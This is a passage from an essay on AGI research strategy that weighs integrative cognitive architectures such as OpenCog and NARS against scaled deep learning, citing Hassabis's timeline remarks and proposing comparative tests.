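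A fair test would vary the model and the loop separately. Researchers could put a series of better models into the same simple loop, then put one model into a series of more elaborate loops, and compare the gains on long tasks. If elaborate loops keep adding a lot even as the models improve, the integrationists were right that architecture matters. If the gains shrink with each new model, the loop was a temporary aid for weak models. Today's agents support the idea that a general system needs memory, planning and action together, but not the idea that people can design the reasoning.

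### Will deep learning stall?

Goertzel and Wang think that general intelligence needs more than deep learning. If they are right, deep learning's current success is a detour, and researchers will eventually return to designs like theirs.

The best support for this comes from Hassabis, who has every reason to believe in deep learning. In an April 2026 interview he said researchers still had to solve several problems, including continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning. NARS and LIDA were designed to learn continually, while a language model's underlying knowledge stays the same until its developers train it again. The builders were working on these problems long before the large laboratories had to address them.

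But Hassabis doesn't think AGI is far away. In December 2025 he told Axios that it could still be five to ten years off, and by October 2026, Tom's Guide reports, he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and others take AI more seriously, so the dates may be a little early. He evidently thinks researchers can fix the problems without starting again.

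A stall in deep learning also wouldn't show that OpenCog or NARS has what is missing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that deep learning stalls before human-level AI, and a 15% chance that one of these designs would then supply the solution. The chance of both is 6%. The solution could instead come from a new kind of network or an idea that nobody has had yet. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 32.5% of respondents thought that completely unknown methods might contribute most to HLMI.

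Evidence for Goertzel and Wang would have to show that larger and better-trained models had stopped improving on some important ability, such as learning a new job over several months. It would also have to show that a system containing Hyperon or NARS does better than a plain language-model agent at the same cost. NARS GPT and similar programs already combine such systems with language models, so researchers could make that comparison now.
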